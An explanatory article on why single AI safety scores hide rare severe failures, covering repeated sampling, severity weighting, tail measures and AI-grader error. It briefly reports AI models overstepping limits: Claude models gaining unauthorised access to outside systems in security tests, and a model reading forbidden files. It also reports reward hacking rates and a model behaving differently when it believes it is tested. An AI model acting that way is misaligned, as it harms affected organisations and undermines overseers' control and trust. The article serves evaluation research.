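# How Combining AI Safety Test Results into One Score Hides Rare Severe Failures

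## How a safety score is built and what a tail failure is

AI safety testing means giving an AI model requests or tasks that could lead to harm and recording what it does. Most tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Model developers, universities, specialised firms and government institutes all run these tests. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed method of scoring. A large benchmark contains thousands of prompts, and since almost nobody has time to read all the responses, testers reduce them to a percentage, an index value, a letter grade or a named level of risk.

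A single safety score is easy to use, but it can be excellent even when a model has a serious tail failure, because such failures barely change the average. In statistics, the tail of a distribution is its far end, where unusual and extreme outcomes lie. In AI testing, a tail failure is a harmful behaviour that is rare across all the tests but severe when it happens, or that occurs only on a few prompts or within a single kind of harm.

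### From one response to a grade

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. In one, the user asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Following that request from the model's response to a final grade shows where information is lost.

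A language model writes by sampling each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a usable phishing email on the next. A tester who records only one response doesn't see what else the model might have written.

A grader then decides whether each response is a failure. At this scale, the grader is far more often an AI model than a person. Angell and colleagues used an AI grader that scores harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A response scored 0.5 therefore passes, as does a flat refusal scored 0. A pass-or-fail record also omits severity, which is how much harm a failure would do, so a clumsy phishing email and working instructions for a nerve agent each count as one failure. Using more than one grader helps with errors, but averaging their scores hides disagreement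 between them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford University, took the mean score of two AI graders. A middling mean can come from two middling scores or from one score at each extreme.

The tester may then repeat the request. If one try in ten yields a usable email, the estimated per-attempt rate, meaning the chance that one try at one prompt produces a failure, is 10%. The recorded result depends on the tester's rule. An average gives 0.1 of a failure, a majority vote gives a pass, and a rule that fails the prompt after any bad response gives a fail. Each rule replaces ten verdicts with one number. Often there is little or nothing to combine, because existing evaluations tend to take only one or a few responses per prompt, as Angell and colleagues point out.

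The email request belongs to the fraud category, one of the kinds of harm that the benchmark tests separately. A category's failure rate is the share of its responses that the grader marks as failures, and its safe rate is one minus the failure rate. Neither rate records which prompts failed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives a reward hacking rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Reward hacking here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so an agent would score 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of its runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. An engineer would want to distinguish these cases because in the second case, the agent has a fault that someone could find and perhaps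 fix.

A composite score is one number computed from the results of several tests or categories. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. Whoever designs the composite chooses how much weight each part gets. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the failures were in fraud, self-harm or help with weapons.

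Some testers convert the number again, into a letter, a word or a risk tier, which is a named level such as "low" or "High" assigned when results cross a threshold or when experts judge that they do. A model that barely qualifies for a grade then gets the same label as one that qualifies easily.

The testers still have the underlying data, and some publish part of it. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, issues a grade for each hazard alongside the overall grade. But publishing more detail can only recover information that the earlier steps kept. A table of failure rates by category shows where the failures are, but not how severe they were if the grader recorded each one only as a fail.

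### Three kinds of tail

Failures can be rare for quite different reasons, and a test that is good at catching one sort may be nearly blind to another.

A rare output is a harmful response to an ordinary prompt that the model usually handles well. Angell and colleagues measured how common these are by asking the same questions repeatedly, without any jailbreak (a trick wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of the 313 requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers instead used random sampling to draw 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

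Grading errors could inflate these numbers. With 10,000 responses per request, a grader that wrongly flagged just one safe response in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as failures even if every response were safe. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the same grader found a harmful answer to fewer than a fifth of the requests sent to Olmo, though it could still err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's. Nobody sends the same harmful request 10,000 times in normal use, but rare outputs still matter because language models have so many users. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens about once a day, on average, in a service that handles a million queries a day, and people now send language models billions daily.

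Rare prompts are a different problem, because the model fails on them nearly every time but the test may not contain them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) isolated this case by fixing the model's settings so that each prompt always gave the same response. The probability of a failure then depends entirely on which prompts come in. The researchers found such prompts for all twelve models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failures were runaway length and, on the open models, endless repetition, which waste computing power but do not help anyone commit a crime. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading their probabilities as rates in real use. The study therefore shows what a tail in the prompts is, but provides little evidence about how many prompts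 draw out dangerous content.

One of the five benchmarks in *HELM Safety* consists of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. Kaiyom and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo both complied with a request for an email persuading strangers to hand over their money, and both refused the other 99. One failure in 100 could be bad luck in the sampling, but two models from different companies failed on the same prompt, which suggests that something about the prompt caused the failures.

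Running a benchmark once cannot show whether failures are rare outputs that any prompt can produce or come from a few rare prompts. Suppose a model fails 100 of 10,000 prompts. Perhaps every prompt has a 1% chance of failure, or perhaps 100 prompts always fail and the rest never do. The failure rate is 1% either way. A tester can tell which is true by sending the 100 failed prompts again, ten times each. About 10 of the 1,000 new responses will be failures if every prompt has a 1% chance of failure, while all 1,000 will be if the same 100 prompts always fail.

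The remaining kind of tail failure occurs in a small category of severe harm. The model may fail often there, on straightforward prompts and on most tries. These failures are rare only as a share of the whole test, because few of the prompts come from that category. A larger test with the same proportions gives the same overall rate, so more sampling does not help. The category's results have to be reported separately.

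### Two invented models

An example with invented numbers shows how large this last effect can be. Models A and B both respond once to each of the same 10,000 prompts, which fall into five categories.

| Category | Prompts | A: failures | A: failure rate | B: failures | B: failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 4,000 | 120 | 3.0% | 40 | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 30 | 1.0% |
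| Self-harm | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.5% |
| Cyberattack help | 900 | 0 | 0.0% | 9 | 1.0% |
| Bioweapons help | 100 | 0 | 0.0% | 11 | 11.0% |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 100 | 1.0% |

B's overall failure rate is half of A's, so B looks twice as safe. But B fails 11% of the bioweapons prompts, while A fails none. A looks safer on the worst-category rate, which is a model's failure rate in the category where it does worst. That rate is 3.0% for A and 11.0% for B.

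B would still rank ahead of A even if it answered all 100 bioweapons prompts. It would then have 189 failures in total, a rate of 1.89%. The bioweapons prompts are 1% of the test, so they cannot change the overall rate by more than one percentage point.

A is not necessarily the better model for every purpose. It fails twice as often as B on self-harm prompts, so a charity running a chat service for teenagers might reasonably choose B. A's zeros also do not show that its true failure rate is zero, because a model that fails one or two percent of the time could still pass all 100 prompts. Nor does the table show whether B's 11 failures came from 11 particular prompts that always get through, or whether each of the 100 gets through about one time in nine. The second case makes misuse easier, since any wording will work if someone keeps trying.

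It is less clear how often real models switch order like this. *SHARP* (2026) measures social harms with 901 prompts per model. Two of the models it tested have almost identical mean risk, but their conditional value at risk, here the average harm over the worst 5% of outcomes, differs by about 0.45 on the method's logarithmic scale, and their order changes with the measure. Across all the models, though, the ranking by tail risk correlates strongly with a ranking by the simple average probability of any harm. At least in that data, a reader with only the averages would have gotten most of the ranking right but been misled about particular pairs.

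### What 210 benchmarks record

Most published safety benchmarks lose information about severity before anyone calculates an average. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

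They also found that 81% (170) test only predefined, known risks, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new variants of risks that researchers already expect. Five look at problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but neglected in safety testing, and two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. This gap arises before any grading or averaging, so if no prompt triggers a failure, no way of reporting the results can reveal it.

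The researchers found the benchmarks by searching the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues and a preprint archive for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "adversarial". They filtered the results by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. New batches stopped showing new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but the researchers continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

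This method is sound for finding out what kinds of practice exist, but weaker for estimating exact percentages, because the 210 are not a random sample and the proportions can still shift after new patterns stop appearing. The search terms also brought in many tests of social bias, so the 79% does not describe benchmarks for weapons or cyberattacks in particular. Every benchmark also counts equally, whether every major laboratory uses it or none does. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. Still, the figure of about four in five could be off by a good deal without changing the broad finding.

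Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the benchmarks they reviewed (34%) state explicitly which risks they don't cover. If the invented test had left out bioweapons, A's failure rate would have been 2.0% and B's 0.9%, almost the same as with the category included. Someone who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether a model did well on the most dangerous prompts, did badly on them, or was never tested on them.

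## What pass or fail leaves out: the severity of a failure

A pass-or-fail grade gives every failure the same weight, so preventing one ghostwritten student essay lowers the failure rate as much as preventing one recipe for a nerve agent. A developer who wants a lower failure rate will probably start with the essays because there are more of them.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per response. To calculate it, a tester multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its severity and adds up the results:

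expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a kind of failure and s is its severity. The failure rate is what this formula gives when every s equals 1. With more realistic severities, the rarest failures can account for nearly all the harm, as in this invented example:

| Failure | Cases per million responses | Harm per case | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insulting the user | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
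| Writing a usable phishing email | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Giving working instructions for a weapon | 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The weapon instructions account for about one in 10,000 of the failures but 99% of the expected harm. Halving the number of insults would cut the failure rate by almost half but reduce expected harm by only about 0.5%.

Rare failures dominate in this way when severity grows faster than frequency shrinks, which is typical of very heavy-tailed distributions. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than exponentially as the level rises. One common form is the power law, in which the chance that a failure does more harm than s is proportional to s^(−α). For α above 1, the worst fraction q of failures causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all the harm. The worst 1% of failures cause about 5% of the harm when α = 3, and about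 66% when α = 1.1. Neither value of α comes from AI data; they illustrate how much the share depends on the tail. When a few failures cause most of the harm, a test of ordinary size will usually underestimate expected harm, because most samples miss those failures.

Developers do reason in these terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Counting incidents can't establish this, because a few severe ones could do more harm than all the rest combined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration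 had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, so any published pass rate would round to 100%. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the failure rate among those that did would be much higher. But even that rate would leave out what happened to the affected organisations.

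### Why an averaged scale can still mislead

One remedy is to grade each response by how harmful it is, but averaging the grades can hide severity again. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 transcripts from each of two invented models on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Model C scores 0.6 on every transcript, so its mean is 0.600. Model D scores 0.5 on 990 transcripts and the maximum of 10 on the remaining ten, yet its mean is lower, at (990 × 0.5 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.595.

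D looks slightly better than C, although D produced ten responses of the worst possible kind and C produced none. The worst 1% of transcripts average 10 for D and 0.6 for C.

Expected harm is itself an average, so averaging scores would work if they were proportional to harm, but scores on a ten-point scale rarely are. In a mean, one catastrophic response scored 10 counts as much as 20 slightly questionable ones scored 0.5. If harm instead doubled with each extra point, the same grades would give an average harm of about 1.5 for C and 11.6 for D, and D would look nearly eight times worse. Most grading scales only put responses in order. A 10 is worse than a 5, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so taking the mean assumes that each extra point adds the same amount of harm.

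### Measuring the worst responses

Testers can describe the upper end of the scores in several ways without knowing how much harm each point represents, but these methods can give conflicting results.

| Summary of 1,000 transcripts | Model C | Model D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| 95th percentile | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 99th percentile | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share scoring 6 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
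| Average of the worst 1% | 0.6 | 10 |

A quantile is the score at or below which a given fraction of the results lie. The 99th percentile measures how bad results get outside the worst 1% of cases, but not how bad that 1% is. D's catastrophic responses make up exactly 1% of its transcripts, so even the 99th percentile excludes them, and D again looks better than C.

The share above a cut-off is the fraction of transcripts that score at or above a chosen level. With a cut-off of 6, it counts all ten of D's worst responses, but it would be the same if they had scored 6 instead of 10.

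Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, depends both on where the tail begins and on how bad it is. For n scored transcripts and a tail fraction q, let k = qn. The formula is

CVaR = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k

where x₁ to xₖ are the k highest scores. *SHARP* uses a common alternative, the average of all outcomes at or above the 95th percentile. The two versions agree when scores are all different. They can differ sharply when many scores are tied: every one of D's transcripts is at or above its 99th percentile of 0.5, so the second version gives 0.595 for D's worst 1%, which is just its overall mean. Coarse grading scales produce a lot of ties, so the version matters.

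All of these measures need more data than people tend to expect. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of transcripts. D's standard deviation is about 0.94, so 1,000 transcripts give a standard error of 0.03, which is six times the gap between C and D. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take roughly 140,000 transcripts from D.

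How precisely a tester can estimate the share of transcripts above a severity cut-off depends on how many transcripts exceed it. If 10 of 1,000 do, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To get a standard error of a fifth of the estimate, the tester needs about 25 transcripts above the cut-off. That requires about 2,500 transcripts in total if the true share is 1%, and about 25,000 if it is 0.1%.

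Quantiles and CVaR are less reliable in a case like D's. If a tester drew 1,000 new transcripts from D, each with a 1% chance of scoring 10, the 99th percentile would be 10 about four times in ten and 0.5 otherwise. The worst 1% would be only ten transcripts. In about one test in eight, six or fewer of them would be catastrophic, and their average score would be 6.2 or lower. With heavy-tailed harm, CVaR, like expected harm, will also be too low if the worst kind of failure has not yet turned up.

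### How much the tail adds in real data

Real models are less neatly arranged than C and D. In *SHARP*, three AI graders scored every answer from 11 models without knowing which model wrote it. They scored bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which concerns invented or misleading information. Each kind of harm gets an intensity h between 0 and 1, and the method combines the four into one number:

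H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

H is close to 1 if any of the four intensities is. The researchers then take L = −log(1 − H), which stretches the top of the scale. H values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. They use L to compare models, not as a probability of real harm. Their CVaR is the average L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901.

| Model | Mean L | CVaR (worst 5%) | Share of total L from the worst 5% |
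|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

The last column is 5% of the CVaR divided by the mean. In the safest model, the worst 45 or so prompts account for more than half of the measured risk. In the riskiest, the worst 45 or so account for only about a fifth, because that model does badly on many more prompts. At least in this group of models, looking at the tail is therefore more important when the average is good.

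The ranking hardly changes between the two measures, though. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The paper's summary says that models with similar mean risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its main results contain no such pair. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least double another's, its mean risk is at least 2.8 times as high. The researchers recommend setting a maximum CVaR and excluding models above it, but a maximum of 4 would admit the same five models as a maximum mean of 0.6.

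One reason for the agreement is that L already gives severe answers extra weight, so its mean partly measures the tail. A plain pass rate might have agreed less well. The tail matters more when a developer is deciding which harm to fix. Epistemic problems, such as invented facts, had the highest average in every model, about 25% above bias, but for several models bias was worse in the tail. A developer looking only at averages would work on epistemic problems first, even if the worst answers were the biased ones. Two of the three graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the tested models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution.

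An error rate also doesn't measure how serious factual errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions from eight fields to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Pairs of AI graders scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention) in half-point steps, and a third grader settled large disagreements. A wrong publication date would score near the low end of this scale and an invented court ruling near the high end.

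Wang summarises each model's errors with a number, b, taken from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists have long found that the number of earthquakes falls by a roughly constant factor with each step up in magnitude. Applied to errors, the relation is

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

where N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, and a reflects how many errors there are altogether. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10 to the power b. A small b therefore means a heavy tail, with relatively many severe errors among the model's mistakes.

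DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong on a benchmark that includes trap questions. DeepSeek's slope b was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122, so errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. If those slopes held from severity 1 to severity 3, about 49 of every 1,000 DeepSeek errors at severity 1 or higher would reach severity 3, compared with about 6 for Ministral. If each extra point also meant ten times as much harm, most of DeepSeek's harm would come from its rare severe errors, because its errors become less than ten times rarer with each point. Most of Ministral's harm would come from small errors, because its errors become more than ten times rarer.

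The frequency of such pairs is less certain. The paper's headline figure is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes, which it attributes to human ratings. But the three human raters scored only 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs. They scored about 35 answers per model, while the method calls for at least 30 errors above the cut-off where the fitted line begins. The figure from the AI graders, 31 pairs, is better supported, but it ranges from 7 to 58 depending on how the two graders' scores are combined.

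Wang also counted directly what share of each model's errors at severity 1 or higher reached severity 3. Across the models, this share was almost unrelated to b, with a rank correlation of 0.13. A straight line was the best fit for only four of the 21 models, and the link between b and model size changed direction when the cut-off changed. A developer who wants to know how often a model makes severe errors would do better to count them than to rely on b.

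Counting small errors is no substitute for counting severe ones. Wang fitted b to the easier questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on the hardest ones. The predictions put the models in roughly the right order, but only four of the 21 came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and 17 were too low. These are factual errors, so we don't yet know whether help with crime or weapons follows the same pattern.

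### A mean or a share above a cut-off

Anthropic's recent reports contain both kinds of summary. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator tried to draw out bad behaviour in simulated situations, in about 4,100 sessions with each model. Another AI model gave the transcripts scores of up to 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour, and Anthropic published the averages.

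The judge scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, even when the subject makes a high score unlikely. A conversation about someone's personal finances, for example, still receives a score for harmful sexual content. The averages for rare behaviours are therefore almost inevitably low, and moving one transcript from the bottom of the scale to the top changes the average by less than 0.003. Anthropic warns that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models. It accurately describes a lower score as a lower "rate or severity", since an average can't separate the two. It also says that very low scores, such as those for help with cyberattacks, mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help.

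For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, Anthropic reported some results as the share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that read the model's internals to look for states such as a belief that it was being tested. A transcript scored 1 if there was no sign of the state, 2 to 5 if the evidence was weak or the state had no visible connection to what the model did, and 6 or higher if the state was connected to a specific choice. For the belief that it was being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher.

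This scale measures how strongly a state is tied to behaviour, not how much harm follows, but it illustrates how a cut-off can distinguish results that a mean can't. If 430 of 1,000 transcripts scored 6 and the other 570 scored 1, the mean would be 3.15. A model with weak signs in every transcript and no effect on any choice could score mostly 3 and have almost the same mean. The share of transcripts reaching the cut-off, which falls where the meaning of the score changes, would be 43% for the first model and zero for the second.

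A cut-off is still pass or fail, though the line is in a more useful place. It treats a 6 and a 10 alike, and its results depend heavily on how the grader scores cases near the line. For harmful behaviour, a second cut-off at 9 would show how many failures were extreme, and testers could publish that number using scores they already have.

### Are severity scales too subjective?

The main objection to weighting failures by severity is that people don't agree on severity, and there is good evidence for this. In Wang's study, agreement between single AI graders was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Single human raters reached 0.66, and the average of three human raters had a reliability of 0.85. The ranking of the models by b also depended on the number of severity levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with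 five levels the correlation fell to 0.16. Yu and colleagues also found that most safety benchmarks with severity levels lack an outside justification for them. A developer that sets its own severity weights can choose ones that make its model look good.

Counting every failure equally is itself a judgement about severity. It gives a nerve agent recipe the same weight as a ghostwritten essay, which few people would defend. Raters who disagree over whether to rate an answer's severity 2.5 or 3 may still agree that it is worse than an answer rated 0.5. Equal weights have the advantage that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results, but testers can get the same protection by publishing severity weights before they run the test.

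Testers can also give reasons for a severity rating that others can check. In one of thousands of trials during external testing, Claude Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated the severity as low because the model did not hide what it did, changed nothing outside the test and used no hacking techniques such as faked credentials. Anthropic has an interest in a low rating for its own model, but readers who disagree can dispute the specific reasons it gave.

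Often a decision doesn't need exact weights. In the earlier example, model A had 200 failures, none on bioweapons prompts, while model B had 100, including 11 on bioweapons prompts. Suppose a bioweapons failure counts as w and every other failure counts as 1. A's total is 200 and B's is 89 + 11w, so B is worse whenever w is greater than about 10. Two experts who set w at 100 and 1,000,000 would both choose A, even though they disagree about how severe a bioweapons failure is.

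## Grader errors and calibration within each category

The accuracy of a failure rate depends on how accurately the grader decides which responses are failures. Testers usually check an AI grader by asking people to label a few hundred responses and counting how often the grader agrees. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) describes a typical check, in which two safety experts labelled 270 responses and the grader agreed with them on 234 (86.7%).

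That figure mixes two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. The grader missed 26 failures and wrongly flagged 10 safe responses. The paper divides both counts by all 270 responses, which gives a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a rate of 3.7% for wrongly flagged responses. It then concludes that the grader misses one violation in ten. But the paper's other figures imply about 195 true failures and 75 safe responses, so the grader missed about 13% of the failures and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses. Sensitivity and specificity were therefore both about 87%.

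About seven in ten of those responses were failures, far more than most released models produce. When failures are rare, overall agreement barely measures whether a grader can find them. If 0.1% of responses are failures, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 99.9% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. The check also includes few responses from rare categories. If bioweapons prompts are 1% of a test, a random sample of 270 responses will contain about three from that category, and quite possibly none of those will be failures.

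### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a model produces 100,000 responses with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A confusion table sets the grader's verdicts against the truth:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All responses | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

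The measured failure rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. The grader rarely flags a safe response, but there are 999 safe responses for every failure, so 92% of the flags are false.

False alarms also make different models look alike. With this grader, a model that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 1.00%, and one that fails twice as often as the model in the table would have 1.18%. In a test of 10,000 responses, chance variation is about as large as the gaps between these rates.

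Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that they combined several AI graders for the MLCommons benchmark and tuned them to pass as few unsafe responses as possible, accepting a high rate of safe responses marked unsafe. They consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the resulting error band can span several grades. The benchmark's top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses. If the graders had 99% specificity, meaning they marked 1% of safe responses unsafe, a model that gave only safe responses would measure about 1% unsafe and miss that grade.

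### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true failure rate. Write r for the true rate, M for the measured rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from true failures that the grader catches and from safe responses that it gets wrong:

M = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening tests:

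r = (M + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. The human-labelled sample can have a different failure rate from the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A tester can therefore include many failures in the sample to measure sensitivity well.

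At low failure rates, though, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect. If the true specificity is 99% but the tester estimates it at 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. An estimate of 98.9% gives a corrected rate below zero.

Errors of that size are hard to avoid. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

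[M(1 − M)/n + r² Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − r)² Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of responses in the test, and people have labelled a true failures and b safe responses to measure the grader. With n = 100,000 and a = b = 1,000, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the rate that the tester wants to estimate. Uncertainty about specificity causes about 99% of the variance.

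Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take more than 300,000 human-labelled safe responses, even with unlimited AI grading. People could get the same precision by grading a random 25,000 responses themselves. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when AI grading is worth correcting. For an AI grader with 99% sensitivity and specificity, it implies that human grading alone is more precise than corrected AI grading when the failure rate is below about 1%. Tail failure rates are usually well below 1%.

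Correcting a grader's results with error rates measured on one model can give wrong estimates for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with questions that have right and wrong answers. The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, it was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident but wrong ranking. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model and publishing the results with confidence intervals.

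### How accuracy varies by category

A grader's error rates also differ between kinds of harm, and the differences can be large enough to lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators at Microsoft labeled 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, generated with the models' content filters switched off. They made 5,000 decisions, one for each response in each of four harm categories, and 146 of those decisions were "harmful". GPT-5, as the grader, was 93.4% accurate, but a grader that marked every response harmless would have been 97.1% accurate.

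| Category | Truly harmful | Found by the grader | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 37 | 18 (49%) | 49 | 67 |
| Sexual content | 58 | 24 (41%) | 23 | 47 |
| Violence | 33 | 21 (64%) | 118 | 139 |
| Self-harm | 18 | 7 (39%) | 43 | 50 |
| All | 146 | 70 (48%) | 233 | 303 |

Sexual content had the most real failures and the fewest flags. Violence had three times as many flags as sexual content but little more than half as many real failures, so a developer relying on this grader would start with the wrong category. Correcting every category with the overall error rates makes this worse. The corrected failure rate is 14.7% for violence, where the true rate is 2.6%, and negative for sexual content, where the true rate is 4.6%.

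Accuracy would also be a poor way to choose between graders. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more accurate than GPT-5, at 96.2%, but found only 32% of the harmful responses. Success at grading prompts does not carry over to grading responses either, since GPT-5 recognised 92% of the harmful prompts in the same study. Two AI models classified GPT-5's errors on responses, with a third settling disagreements, and attributed 63 of the 76 harmful responses it missed to educational, fictional or similar framing. The counts per category are small and the prompts came from one company's annotators, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a grader that tends to miss harmful content presented as a lesson is worrying for weapons questions, where a harmful answer may well look like a chemistry lesson.

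### Language, style and unfamiliar prompts

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) tested whether graders give the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm and crime. The researchers translated the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi and gave all the versions to six AI graders. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

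When judging whether a response was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.80 for the violence group and 0.46 for the advice group. Gemma 3 27B had 0.75 and 0.29. Another grader, Command-A, gave matching verdicts on the advice answers 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Almost all its verdicts were "safe", and two graders that each flag a random 1% of responses would agree 98% of the time, so Command-A's high agreement is no evidence that it can recognise unsafe advice. The researchers point out that alpha is also unreliable when one verdict is this dominant. Without human labels, they could measure only consistency, not accuracy.

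A response's writing style also affects grader errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses as stories without changing what they disclosed. A human annotator's labels for the stories all matched the original labels. But the grader from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses after the rewrite, up from 6. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but raised more false alarms. A model that tends to answer harmful requests with fiction would therefore get a better safety score from most of these graders than one that gives the same information in plain prose.

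Style can also produce false alarms. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) includes empty replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One grader gave these replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its instructions were to treat them as harmless.

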